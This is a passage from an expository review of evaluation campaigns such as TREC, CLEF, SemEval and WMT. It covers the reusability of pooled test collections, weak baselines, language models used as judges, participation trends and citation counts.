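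Ferro and Silvello found that searching within a single language improved over the decade for many of the languages, though not every year. Searching in one language for documents in another improved more in the later years, probably because better dictionaries and translation tools became available. The best results usually came by a task's third year and sometimes by its second. They took this as support for the rule of thumb that three years is long enough for a task. Three years is also the median length of TREC's tracks.

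When scores are standardised against the average of the same year's systems, they do not change if every system improves by the same amount. A rising score for the best system can also mean that it has pulled ahead of weak competitors. The plateau after the third year could therefore mean that the task had stopped producing progress or that the other teams had caught up with the leaders. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem at TREC by using unchanged systems.

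### Measuring how systems age

LongEval, a CLEF lab that began in 2023, tests how well a system keeps working as time passes and the data become less like what its developers had when they built it. Other campaigns mostly use new data to compare new systems.

LongEval's first search task used queries and web pages from Qwant, a French search engine. Teams built their systems on data from June 2022, and the organisers tested them on data from July and September. The relevance labels came from users' clicks, so the organisers could build a new test for each month without paying assessors. But users can click only on results Qwant shows them, so the labels may favour systems that resemble Qwant's own.

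The lab reports the relative drop in a system's score. A system that scores 0.40 at first and 0.36 three months later has lost 10%. This drop alone does not show that the system has become less effective, because the later queries may be harder. If a plain keyword search used as a baseline falls from 0.30 to 0.24 over the same period, it has lost 20%, so the first system has declined proportionally less than the baseline.

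Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024) found in *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* that changes in the documents, queries and judgments could affect both systems' average scores and how the systems compared with one another. The system that scores best on an old test may therefore not be the best one to use today, even if nobody has trained on the test or tuned against it.

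## Judging the answers and reusing old test collections

Researchers can use a campaign's test data for decades after the workshop, but they should do so only if the old judgments score new systems fairly and they compare those systems with suitable ones. The judgments in the best-studied of TREC's early search collections have held up well, but much of the research that used those collections made poor comparisons. For newer tasks, in which systems write their own answers, reuse still requires new judging.

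### Checking a pooled collection

*Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) calls a collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it is also fair to other systems. Reusability is harder to achieve because assessors read only the documents the original systems ranked highly, and everything else counts as not relevant.

The standard check, the leave-out-uniques test, goes back to Zobel's *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). It treats each original run in turn as if it had arrived after the judging:

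1. Score the run with the published judgments.
2. Find the relevant documents that no other run brought into the pool, and count them as not relevant.
3. Score the run again and note how far it falls.

Suppose a run found 40 relevant documents, two of which no other run had ranked high enough for the pool. If its team had skipped that year, nobody would have judged those two, and the run would have got credit for only 38.

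Soboroff and Awad report that on the TREC-5 collection from 1996, a run's unique documents raised its score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. On the TREC-3 collection, the average was 2.2%. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems seemed reliable even though the pools had missed relevant documents.

Runs from one team tend to find the same documents, which can hide how much the pool depended on that team. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, therefore used a stricter version that removes every relevant document found by only one team. They give these averages:

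| Collection | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| TREC-8 ad hoc | 0.8% |
| TREC-9 web | 1.1% |
| TREC-8 cross-language | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001 cross-language | 8.0% |

Changing the assessors can shift scores by as much as the first two figures, so researchers treated shifts of that size as noise. The cross-language collections need more care, especially when a new system ranks many unjudged documents near the top.

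The test can also miss a bias completely. If the original systems all worked in similar ways, they found mostly the same documents, and few were unique to one system. The test will then show only small changes, even if a different kind of system would find many relevant documents that nobody has judged.

### Why shallow pools fail in large collections

Most search systems rank documents that contain the query's words first. Suppose 60 documents in a small collection contain the words in a topic's title. A pool of the top 100 documents from each run then also includes relevant documents with different wording. In a collection ten times as large, about 600 documents contain the title words, and they can fill all 100 places. Assessors then never see the relevant documents that use other words, and a later system that finds them gets no credit for it.

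Buckley and colleagues found this bias in AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news stories that TREC used in 2005. The organisers pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. One run used queries built from the 250 most common words in documents already judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. Its score was close to the median, but it found about 405 relevant documents that no other run found. No run had contributed such a high proportion of unique relevant documents to any of TREC's main ad hoc collections. Without its unique documents, the run's score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of almost a quarter.

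NIST had expected the AQUAINT pool to be reliable because the runs were unusually diverse and experiments on older collections had suggested that pooling only 50 documents per run made little difference. But those collections were about half the size of AQUAINT and had about a third as many news stories, the source of most relevant documents.

Organisers have tried to reduce the amount of judging by being more selective about which documents to judge. For a 2017 collection, TREC tried a method that favours documents from runs that have already supplied relevant ones. Voorhees reports that the collection was less reusable than hoped because it had too few judgments, and that such methods can even be unfair to the original runs. One topic had 324 known relevant documents, and a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. In a simulation with a small judging budget, about a third of the relevant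 documents that the method selected came from that run. Organisers should therefore not simply try to find as many relevant documents as possible, because a smaller but less biased set can give a fairer ranking.

Short deadlines also lead to shallow pools. In 2020 TREC ran five rounds of a task on searching coronavirus research, with less than ten days for each early batch of judgments. When Voorhees ranked the first-round runs by their top five results, adding the second round's judgments moved one run by 33 places.

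### Neural systems on a 1999 collection

Neural search systems gave researchers a new reason to distrust old pools. They can match texts that share a meaning but few words, so they might find relevant documents that the systems of the 1990s missed. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested this in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, using the TREC-8 ad hoc collection from 1999. The collection has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, and the original assessors made 86,830 judgments on the top 100 documents from 71 runs.

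The researchers produced five new runs, two from keyword search and three from different kinds of neural system. They added 52 runs from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pools, so that the newly judged documents would not come only from a handful of modern systems. They then pooled the top 50 documents from each run and removed those that already had a judgment. TREC assessors read the remaining 3,842 without knowing which system had found them. They were not the assessors from 1999, so they first looked through the old judgments to see how their predecessors had judged each topic.

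Only 158 of the 3,842 documents, about 4%, were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics gained no relevant documents. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs twice, once with the old judgments and once with the expanded set. The table shows some of the results, scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks the relevant documents near the top.

| Run | Score and rank, old judgments | Score and rank, expanded judgments |
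|---|---|---|
| Best 1999 run with human help | 0.469 (1st) | 0.459 (1st) |
| Best automatic 1999 run | 0.330 (11th) | 0.326 (11th) |
| Keyword search with added query terms | 0.275 (50th) | 0.272 (50th) |
| Neural system that reorders keyword results | 0.273 (52nd) | 0.272 (51st) |
| Plain keyword search | 0.252 (76th) | 0.250 (74th) |
| Neural system that learns word weights | 0.234 (85th) | 0.233 (84th) |
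| Neural system that compares vectors | 0.221 (96th) | 0.220 (96th) |

The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, τ equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that change order. The result was 0.9933, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs among the 134 runs changed order.

This is strong evidence that the old judgments were fair to these three neural systems, but two of the systems did worse than plain keyword search. They had been trained on other data and not adapted to news, and better versions might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think a serious bias is still unlikely, because a system would have to find many such documents and rank them above most of the known relevant ones, on many topics. Results on single topics are less stable. On one hard topic, the new judgments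 lifted the neural reordering system by 53 places, although its score rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

Much of the TREC-8 collection's quality comes from people who searched by hand in 1999. They found 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic run had contributed. When the researchers deleted these documents and built new pools without manual runs, the neural and other automatic systems recovered fewer than 100 of them, but the ranking of the runs barely changed. Voorhees and colleagues expect similar results for TREC-6 and TREC-7, which TREC built in the same way, but collections with shallow pools need their own tests. TREC-8 was one of TREC's most expensive collections, and pooling at that depth would be hard to afford for today's much larger collections.

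### Weak baselines

Even with sound judgments, a researcher can make a new method look good by comparing it with a weak baseline, one that is easy to beat. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) blamed such comparisons for an illusion of progress on old TREC collections. The baselines often scored below the median of the original TREC runs. Terrier, a free public search system, was a better baseline. In their companion survey, Armstrong and colleagues note that it scored 0.248 on the TREC-7 collection, higher than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005.

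The title refers to a problem with combining improvements. Suppose two new methods each raise a simple system's score by 10%. If both work by adding related words to the query, using them together may still raise the score by only about 10%. A system that already adds such words may gain nothing from either. A method can therefore improve on a weak baseline without helping anyone who has a good system.

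The problem continued after 2009. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) gave two examples from recent papers on Robust04, a 2004 collection with the same documents as TREC-8 but more topics. In one, a new neural model scored 0.2971. Lin tuned a much older method, keyword search with added query terms, and it scored 0.2973.

Two papers were too few to show how common this was, so for *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues collected 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that reported comparable scores on Robust04.

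| Result on Robust04 | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median TREC run | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the median TREC run | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned keyword search with added terms | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| Best result above the top TREC run | 6 (6%) | 0 |

The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper, and scores showed no upward trend. Some of the papers had other aims, such as making search faster, so a low score was not always a failure. Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to a well-tuned keyword system. Only one produced a statistically significant gain, from 0.299 to 0.313 under one way of splitting the topics into training and test sets and from 0.303 to 0.315 under another.

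#### Replies to the criticism

In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues argue that the 2009 graphs made progress look worse than it was. TREC topics come with a short title and longer explanations, and the full text gives a system more information than the title alone. The graphs compared title-only experiments with the best TREC score, which usually came from a system that used the full text. On every collection that Kharazmi and colleagues replotted, later title-only results beat TREC's best title-only score more than once, and on some collections most papers beat it.

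However, their own experiments supported the warning about baselines. They took 71 runs from TREC's Web track and applied six methods for making search results more varied. A significant gain on a weak run did not reliably predict a gain on a strong one, and some methods made strong runs worse. Testing on several weak runs did not solve the problem. The replies therefore do much more to weaken the claim that search had stopped improving than to weaken the criticism of baselines.

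Neural systems also improved soon afterwards. Lin withdrew the 2018 criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing rapid progress in the intervening year. Voorhees and colleagues note that later neural systems beat the best original run on Robust04. Researchers could thus still see a large improvement on a collection about fifteen years old, although they had long been able to tune their systems to its topics and judgments.

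A campaign edition lists a new method in the same table as every other method entered that year, but researchers who reuse the data on their own choose which methods to compare theirs with. Journals and conferences could remove much of this freedom by requiring authors to report the best known score on the collection alongside their own.

### Why generated answers are harder to reuse

The documents in a search collection stay the same, so judgments of them can be reused. If an assessor judged a document relevant to a topic in 1999, any system that returns it for that topic today gets credit. A language model may write a different answer every time, so the judgment of one answer can't simply be applied to another.

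TREC scores written answers by checking them against "nuggets", the points that a good answer should contain. Soboroff and Awad describe the process for the RAG track:

1. Assessors read passages that the systems found and write a short sentence about each relevant one.
2. They turn these sentences into a list of nuggets for the topic.
3. They check whether each sentence in an answer cites a relevant document, and whether that document supports the sentence.
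4. They match the sentences that pass both checks to the nuggets.

Suppose a topic has five nuggets and a system writes six sentences. One sentence cites an irrelevant document, and another cites a relevant document that does not support it. Three of the other four sentences each cover a different nugget, and the fourth covers none. The answer covers three of the five nuggets, or 60%, and half of its sentences contribute to that coverage.

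This method catches many invented claims, but a false sentence can pass if the cited document contains the same error. A true sentence with a bad citation gets no credit. The score also doesn't measure how well the answer is organised, so shuffling its sentences would not change it.

A later researcher can reuse the documents and the list of nuggets, but someone still has to check the new answer's citations and match its sentences to the nuggets. The new answer may cite documents that nobody has judged. It may also make a good point that is missing from the list because no earlier system found a source for it, the same weakness pooling has in a search collection.

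### Language models as judges

A language model could do this checking for any number of new answers, at little cost. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes an automatic judge built for TREC's 2025 track on assessing news articles. It used an open-weight OpenAI model to compare new reports with question lists and answers that people had written. Scoring all the submitted question pairs and 780 reports took about 13 hours on a single graphics processor. The judge's ranking of 33 runs had a τ of 0.678 with the human ranking, so it reversed about 85 of the 528 pairs of runs. The paper cites higher values for other automatic judges, with a τ of about 0.8 for checking citations in the 2024 RAG track and between 0.73 and 0.90 for a method based on nuggets.

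Automatic judgments look worse on single passages. In the 2025 RAG track, five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance judgments, and Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best agreed with the human assessors only 30 to 34% of the time. The track graded passages from 0 to 4, so if the figure counts only exact matches, a grade of 3 instead of 4 counts as complete disagreement.

Low agreement on single items does not rule out automatic judging. Human assessors also disagree with each other, and with themselves on different days, yet the ranking of systems usually stays stable when the assessors change. Their disagreements mostly cancel out over many topics because they have little to do with which system found a document. A language model's errors may not cancel out, because many of the systems it judges are built on the same model or a closely related one and could share its mistakes.

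*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested one version of this concern. The researchers planted false claims in source passages and had language models write answers from them. Other copies of the models judged the answers against the original passages. For each answer, the researchers compared the judgement from a copy of the model that wrote it with the judgements from other models. They found no robust evidence that models broadly miss such errors in their own answers. This result is reassuring about planted factual errors, but the study did not test whether a judge prefers its own style or fails to recognise a good answer that it could not have written.

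#### Why agreement with old rankings is not enough

NIST accepts that research on written answers needs automatic measures, but its call for 2027 tracks describes these measures as research topics and not yet accepted practice. Anyone who proposes one must explain how they will validate it, and a correlation with past TREC rankings is not enough.

A high correlation can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 20 systems fall into four groups of five, from very good to very poor. A judge ranks the four groups correctly but orders the systems within each group at random. On average, it will get 20 of the 190 pairs wrong, for a τ of 0.79. That is about as high as some published results, but the judge cannot tell which of the five best systems is best.

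Past rankings also come from systems whose developers had not tuned them to the new judge. Once a judge becomes the official measure, teams have a reason to train their systems to score well with it. This probably explains much of why Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT led WMT's automatic ranking in 2025 but fell well behind when people judged the translations.

WMT's organisers tried to guard against the faults of any single metric by putting several on a common scale and averaging them with equal weight, as Kocmi and colleagues explain. Some of the metrics compared a system's translation with a human one where it existed, and others compared it only with the source text. Averaging works best when the metrics have different weaknesses and no system has learned to exploit them. But some teams had trained their systems on scores from GEMBA-ESA, one of the averaged metrics, which uses a language model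 to rate translations. The metrics also disagreed a great deal. When each metric sorted the translations of a paragraph into ten bands, at least two metrics put the same translation six or more bands apart in 24% of cases.

Human judges still placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group of smaller, published models for 10 language pairs, so the automatic ranking had not rated a bad system highly. But the organisers also used that ranking to choose which systems people would judge, usually 18 per language pair. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. If the metrics had badly underrated a system, human judges might never have seen it.

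Human scores can also be unreliable. On translations that every annotator for a language scored, the average correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. If an automatic judge's scores differ from those of a single Maasai annotator, the judge may not be wrong. Organisers need enough human scores to measure how much annotators disagree before they can properly validate a judge.

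#### The AutoJudge track

In 2026 TREC added a track called AutoJudge to test automatic and partly automatic methods of judging answers. Researchers run these methods on answers from that year's tracks on RAG, multilingual reports and questions about videos. Where human assessors judge the same answers, the organisers can compare each method's judgments with theirs on systems that no one has ranked before.

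The comparison would be most useful if it reported agreement among the best few systems separately, since those are the hardest to rank and the ones readers care about most. The organisers could also include a system trained to score well with the automatic judge. If people rated that system much lower than the judge did, teams could exploit the judge in a real campaign.

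## Who takes part and what the numbers show

The value of a campaign's results depends on who enters, because pooling and any fair trial of an automatic judge both need results from many different kinds of system. Most campaigns publish some measure of participation, but they count different things. Turnout can also rise without results improving, as happened in TREC's ad hoc task in the 1990s.

### Why TREC's total rises and falls

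The table gives TREC's first and latest years and the main highs and lows in between, from the yearly counts that Soboroff and Awad publish.

| Year | Groups at TREC | Largest track | Groups in that track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 22 | Ad Hoc | 18 |
| 2005 | 117 | Genomics | 41 |
| 2008 | 56 | Blog | 25 |
| 2011 | 121 | Microblog | 58 |
| 2023 | 46 | Deep Learning | 14 |
| 2025 | 73 | RAG | 23 |

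A single popular track can greatly change how many groups take part in TREC. In 2011, the record year, TREC introduced a track on searching short social-media posts, which drew 58 groups, and one on searching medical records, which drew 29. By 2013 the medical track had ended, the social-media track was down to 20 groups, and TREC as a whole had 60.

Soboroff and Awad do not explain the swings, but their figures for each track help show what happened. TREC lost 41% of its groups between 2007 and 2008 and 35% between 2021 and 2022. The next table breaks down both falls by entries, counting one entry for each track a group joined.

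| | 2007 to 2008 | 2021 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups at TREC | 95 to 56 | 74 to 48 |
| Entries lost with tracks that ended | 65 | 24 |
| Entries in tracks that continued | 69 to 63 | 72 to 44 |
| Entries gained with new tracks | 15 | 19 |

In 2008 most of the loss came from the end of three tracks, which covered question answering, genomics and spam. The four continuing tracks kept nearly all their entries. The loss was mainly due to the change in which tracks were offered, and some of the missing teams may have moved to another campaign that covered their subject.

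The decline in 2022 is a stronger sign of trouble, because teams could have returned to the same tracks and did not. Four of the five continuing tracks shrank, and the clinical trials track went from 26 groups to 11. The counts do not show why those teams left.

Participation in TREC recovered from 46 groups to 68 in 2024, partly because TREC took in tasks from other campaigns. Its new RAG track drew 25 groups, but two video tasks from TRECVID and a biomedical task from the Text Analysis Conference had 22 entries between them, and many of those teams had probably been taking part in the other campaigns already.

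A group is not always a separate institution. Seven of the 73 groups in 2025 appear to belong to one language-technology centre at Johns Hopkins University. Another group is a thesis project at TU Wien, and one is made up of the organisers of the product search track. A change of five or ten groups from one year to the next may therefore mean very little.

### SemEval's growth and the pull of easy tasks

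SemEval grew much faster than TREC. Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020), in *What is SemEval evaluating?*, studied 96 tasks from 2012 to 2019. They counted each team once for every task in which it submitted results, and the total rose from 62 in 2012 to 646 in 2019.

Most of the late growth came from sentiment analysis, in which a system identifies the opinion or emotion in a text, often by choosing a label such as "positive" or "negative". The table shows the last three years. Some of the figures for 2017 and 2018 are approximate because they are calculated from the totals and growth rates that Wysocki and colleagues report.

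| Year | All teams | Sentiment tasks | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 220 | About 88 | 132 |
| 2018 | About 282 | About 167 | 115 |
| 2019 | 646 | 542 | 104 |

Outside sentiment analysis, SemEval lost about a fifth of its teams in two years, although its total participation still looked very strong. Some tasks had almost no teams to compare. Three teams submitted results to a task on answering mathematical questions, four to one on working out who is meant in a conversation, and one to a task on interpreting expressions of time.

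Wysocki and colleagues suggest that ready-made machine-learning software caused the split. A team can download a text classifier, train it on the organisers' examples and submit labels within days. Such software is harder to adapt to a task that requires a program, a timeline or a graph of meanings. In 2018 and 2019, tasks that required outputs like these, or questions and answers, attracted an average of 7 teams, while tasks with simpler outputs attracted 43.5. The averages had been much closer from 2012 to 2017, at 8.3 and 13.9.

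#### How popularity could make a campaign stale

If teams favour standard classification tasks, organisers have a reason to propose more of them. SemEval's *Call for Task Proposals* for 2026 lists likely participation among its selection criteria, which gives another classification task an advantage over an unfamiliar one. SemEval also gives weight to novelty, which favours unfamiliar tasks. But a campaign that kept choosing tasks for their popularity could grow every year while testing a narrower range of abilities.

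Wysocki and colleagues found signs of this narrowing. The variety of outputs and scoring measures fell in the later years. Languages other than English appeared 14 times in the 2017 tasks but only three times in 2019.

First place can also mean less in a task with many entrants, because the best score among equally good systems tends to rise with the number of entries. On a test of 1,000 texts, if every system has a true accuracy of 80% and makes its mistakes independently, the best of four will score about 81.3% on average, and the best of 100 about 83.2%. The effect is smaller when systems make the same mistakes, but the winner of a large contest still needs a bigger lead to show that its system is really better.

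The evidence that popularity makes tests stale is indirect, though, because Wysocki and colleagues did not measure whether scores on the sentiment tasks had stopped separating good systems from bad ones. Part of the fall in other tasks may also reflect how few were offered, since SemEval ran an average of five semantic-analysis tasks a year until 2017 and only two in 2018 and 2019. A task with only one team may be hard, but it may also be badly explained or uninteresting.

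A task in a popular format can still pose a new problem. SemEval's 2025 task on emotion detection was another labelling task, but it covered more than 30 languages, most of which have little data for training language software. Teams could therefore produce new results with familiar tools.

#### The case for easy tasks

SemEval exists partly to bring in newcomers. Under its *Second Call for Task Proposals*, for 2025, organisers provide a simple working system as a starting point, to make taking part easier. SemEval's announcement of a 2026 task on ambiguous words invited "researchers and students of all experience levels". Students who enter learn to handle data, meet a deadline and write up an experiment, even if their system ranks low.

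Wysocki and colleagues accept this purpose but think it has begun to crowd out research. They recommend separating tasks for training or competition from tasks for research. This seems sensible, because the two should be judged differently. A training task can repeat a well-understood problem for years. A research task with three teams may succeed if it shows what current methods cannot do and the organisers run enough baseline systems to make the comparison useful.

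Separating easy tasks from hard ones also has drawbacks. Some newcomers try a hard problem because it is offered alongside an easy one in the same programme, and labelling a task as suitable for beginners could drive experienced teams away from it.

### Sign-ups, submissions and attendance

SemEval's recent proceedings give the number of papers, which makes comparison with 2019 difficult. Ojha, Doğruöz and colleagues (2024), in *The 18th International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation (SemEval-2024)*, report 279 papers from participants in ten tasks. Rosenthal, Rosá and colleagues (2025), in *The 19th International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation (SemEval-2025)*, report 332 papers, of which 11 describe the tasks and 321 come from participants. That is about 28 participant papers per task in 2024 and 29 in 2025, so participation seems to have been steady.

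Figures for single tasks show how much the choice of measure matters. The table draws on *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues), *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (2025), *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) and *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Signed up | Final results | Papers from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion detection, 2025 | Over 700 participants | Over 200 teams | 93 |
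| Narratives in online news, 2025 | 310 teams | 66 teams | Not stated |
| Finding fact-checked claims, 2025 | 179 participants | 31 teams | 23 |
| Sentiment analysis, 2026 | Over 400 participants | 112 submissions | 42 |

Only about a fifth of the teams that registered for the news task submitted official results. Signing up takes a few minutes, and some teams may have done it only to get the data. Other 2026 tasks had similar gaps. A task on online polarisation attracted more than 1,000 participants, and 67 teams made final submissions. Another, on knowledge of different cultures, ended with 62 teams but only 19 papers.

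The share of teams that write a paper also varies, from under half in emotion detection to about three quarters in claim-finding. If the overall share for the 2025 edition fell between these two, its 321 papers would represent roughly 430 to 700 entries, making SemEval about as large as in 2019 or somewhat smaller. Two tasks are limited evidence for that estimate, but it is safer than comparing 321 papers with 646 teams and concluding that participation had halved.

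Emotion detection accounted for 93 of the 321 papers, or 29%. Labelling tasks still attract many participants, though no single subject seems to dominate as sentiment analysis did in 2019.

CLEF's best-known figure, a record 254 in 2025, is the number of people who attended the meeting, 214 of them in person. Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues report that 71% came from Europe and that CLEF allowed online registration only in exceptional circumstances. The total includes people who came for the talks and research papers, and it leaves out teams that submitted runs but could not travel to Madrid. It is good evidence that the community around CLEF is lively, but judging a single lab would require the number of teams that submitted runs to it, and preferably how many had come back from the year before.

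Kocmi and colleagues report that WMT's main translation task had about a third more teams in 2025 than in 2024, but that submissions fell from 105 to 96. On average, then, each team submitted fewer versions of its system.

### When the strongest systems do not enter

Large language models have made it harder to tell what a contest measures. Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 translation systems in 2025, but participating teams submitted only 36 of them. The organisers added the other 24, which were 20 general language models, three online translation services and one dedicated translation model. The best system overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among those 24.

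WMT also ranked models that were not entered in the campaign. Without them, some teams would have looked like the best in the world in languages where one of those models translated better. Adding them was cheap, as the organisers estimated that running 14 language models on the main test set cost about $410, including $251 for Gemini.

However, a model may do worse when the organisers run it than when its developer does. The organisers gave every model the same general instructions and acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged models tuned to particular translation prompts. They also left step-by-step reasoning on for Gemini but turned it off for Qwen3-235B, a large open model from China, to avoid errors in collecting its answers. Some of the gap between those two models may therefore come from the settings.

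Developers may have little reason to enter a campaign. A company can wait until the test is public, run its own model on it and then decide whether to publish the score. TREC also bans participants from using their results in advertising, which removes one reward for doing well.

#### Many entries, few underlying models

Participating teams often build on the same models. Of the 36 WMT teams, seven started from Qwen models, six from the European model EuroLLM and four from Google's Gemma. These contests therefore compare what teams add to a model at least as much as they compare the models themselves.

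The WMT results show roughly how much teams added. The table lists each system's best rank in any language pair. A range such as 6–10 means the system's exact rank within it was uncertain.

| Underlying model | Best rank when organisers ran it | Best ranks of teams that built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 6–10 | 1–4 and 10–15 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 9–13 | 5–10 and 7 |
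| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 14–16 | 12–17, 13–16, 16 and 16–17 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | Not run | 1, 1–3, 7–8 and 14–15 |

These ranks come from different language pairs, so the difference between two ranks does not measure a team's contribution. They do suggest that teams starting from the same model can finish with very different ranks. Some of the best entries were built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, but the organisers did not run that model on its own, so nobody can say how much of those entries' success came from the teams' work. A campaign could measure this by running every popular underlying model unchanged and reporting each team's gain over it in the same language pair.

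Xiao (2026), in *Beyond Free-Form Generation*, looked at what teams built around their models in 76 systems from SemEval, TREC and WMT tasks between 2023 and 2025. The systems were chosen from the top, middle and bottom of the rankings, and 42 of them used a generative language model. Of the 39 that Xiao could classify by type of output, 29 combined free-form generation with a step that scored, ranked or selected among options. A typical entry might have a model write several translations and then use a second program to pick the best. Only seven relied on free-form generation alone.

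Such work is useful to anyone who has to get good results from a model they did not build, but its value may not last. If a new model can do by itself what last year's winner achieved with an elaborate selection step, the ranking goes out of date even though the test questions were new.

Shared models also reduce the variety that pooling relies on. Twenty search systems built on one language model may all miss the same relevant documents, and the leave-out-uniques test would not reveal that those documents were missed.

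Language models have also made it easier to enter. Eight WMT entries used prompts without training a model. At SemEval, one researcher working alone entered a 2025 task on idioms with a system that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI models, according to *Proceedings of the 19th International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation (SemEval-2025)* (2025). Easy entry is thus no longer limited to simple labelling tasks. This may bring more teams to unusual problems, which would partly address the worry Wysocki and colleagues raised in 2020.

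### Why teams enter and what they leave out

The most detailed evidence on participants' motives comes from Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*. They surveyed language-technology researchers between April and June 2017 and analysed 167 responses. Of the 138 respondents who had taken part in a shared task, 80% had done so at least twice. Respondents found the survey through mailing lists and social media and chose whether to answer, so they may not be typical. Their answers also predate today's language models.

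In their comments, respondents valued the sense of community and the chance to learn a new field quickly. Many also wanted to win. Of the respondents, 66% said they tended to tune their systems to the scoring measure instead of to real use, and 40% said they always did. Several said there was little point in entering otherwise. A campaign can therefore attract honest, hard-working teams and still reward systems that do better on the test than in real use.

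Respondents were divided on whether success mattered for future funding, but 81% thought that well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage in the contest. Language models may have both reduced and increased that advantage, since a small team can now download or rent a strong model but usually cannot afford to train one.

Five respondents had considered taking part but pulled out. Parra Escartín and colleagues list reasons that include poor documentation, hard-to-get data, unexpected work and systems that were not ready in time. The researchers had suspected that fear of a low ranking might be another reason. It is not on their list, but people may be reluctant to admit to it. At WMT in 2025, seven of the 43 registered teams withdrew or were disqualified.

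#### Missing failures

Seven in ten respondents tended to report positive results over negative ones. Some thought only the best systems needed a full description, and others blamed page limits or the difficulty of publishing failures. To judge whether a task is stale when scores stop rising, organisers need to know whether teams tried many different ideas without success or all submitted versions of the same one. The ranking lists only scores, and the teams with the most to report about what failed are often the least likely to write a paper.

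Who takes part also affects whether anyone can check the successes. Sixty-four percent of respondents saw a lack of replicability in some shared tasks, and some commented that company and government teams revealed less about their methods.

Parra Escartín and colleagues mention one attempt to make weaker results public. The organisers of a language-generation challenge let teams in the lower half of the ranking withdraw or anonymise their results. Both options protect a team's reputation equally well, but withdrawal loses the evidence, so organisers who want a full record should offer only anonymity.

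#### Organisers who compete

Sixty per cent of respondents leaned towards allowing organisers to enter their own tasks, and many commenters asked for openness about who had done so. Opponents worried that organisers know the data too well, while supporters feared that a ban would discourage people from organising.

These roles can overlap, as they did at WMT 2025. Kocmi, one of the organisers, works for Cohere, and one entry used Cohere's Command A model. That model also served as one of the five automatic metrics that helped choose which systems people would judge. The organisers disclosed all of this, the other four metrics limited the model's influence, and the Cohere-based entry ranked no higher than fifth or sixth in any language pair. Still, a campaign can avoid doubts about bias by not using a model as a metric when an entry is built on it.

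WMT also collects information from teams that never write a full paper. To qualify for human judging in 2025, a team had to send a short description of its system within a week of the deadline, though three teams still supplied no information about their methods. Answering one more question, about what they tried and abandoned, would take each team a few minutes and help the next organisers tell a hard problem from one that few people had seriously attempted.

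## What citations of campaign papers measure

Turnout is the number of teams that enter an edition, while citations give some idea of who uses the work afterwards. Once a task has ended, citations may be the only public sign of continued interest. Angelini, Ferro and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring and Analyzing the Scholarly Impact of Experimental Evaluation Initiatives*, hoped that citation counts would help organisers decide which activities to continue and which to suspend. They are hard to use this way because researchers cite campaign papers for different reasons, and the total does not distinguish between them.

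### The published counts

*The Scholarly Impact of CLEF (2000–2009)* (Tsikrika, Larsen and colleagues, 2013) is the most detailed study and covers CLEF's first ten years. In April 2013, the researchers looked up citations for all 873 papers in the proceedings. They found 9,137 in Google Scholar with one search tool and 8,878 with another, but only 905 in Scopus, a database that indexes fewer kinds of publication. Scopus lacked the proceedings for 2000 and 2001, but that explains little of the gap, because Google Scholar had 8.5 times as many citations as Scopus for the eight later editions alone.

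The choice of database also affects which papers look important. The overview of CLEF's 2005 question-answering lab ranked fifth in Google Scholar, with 91 citations, and 290th in Scopus, with four. But Google Scholar can wrongly combine the citations of two papers with similar titles. *Assessing the Scholarly Impact of ImageCLEF* (Tsikrika, Seco de Herrera and Müller, 2011) notes that this can happen when CLEF authors publish the same work in both workshop and proceedings versions. Some of the 9,137 citations may therefore belong to workshop papers.

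Three other studies used Google Scholar but selected papers differently. *The Scholarly Impact of TRECVid (2003-2009)* (Thornley, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) included papers that used TRECVID's data or scoring, or described a technique tried there, and left out those that only mentioned TRECVID. *Scholarly Influence of the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum eHealth* (Suominen, Kelly and Goeuriot, 2018) covered CLEF's health lab. Wysocki and colleagues counted citations only of SemEval's overview papers.

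| Campaign | Papers counted | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF, 2000–2009 | 873 proceedings papers | 9,137 | 10.5 |
| TRECVID, 2003–2009 | 2,073 papers that relied on the campaign | 15,828 | 7.6 |
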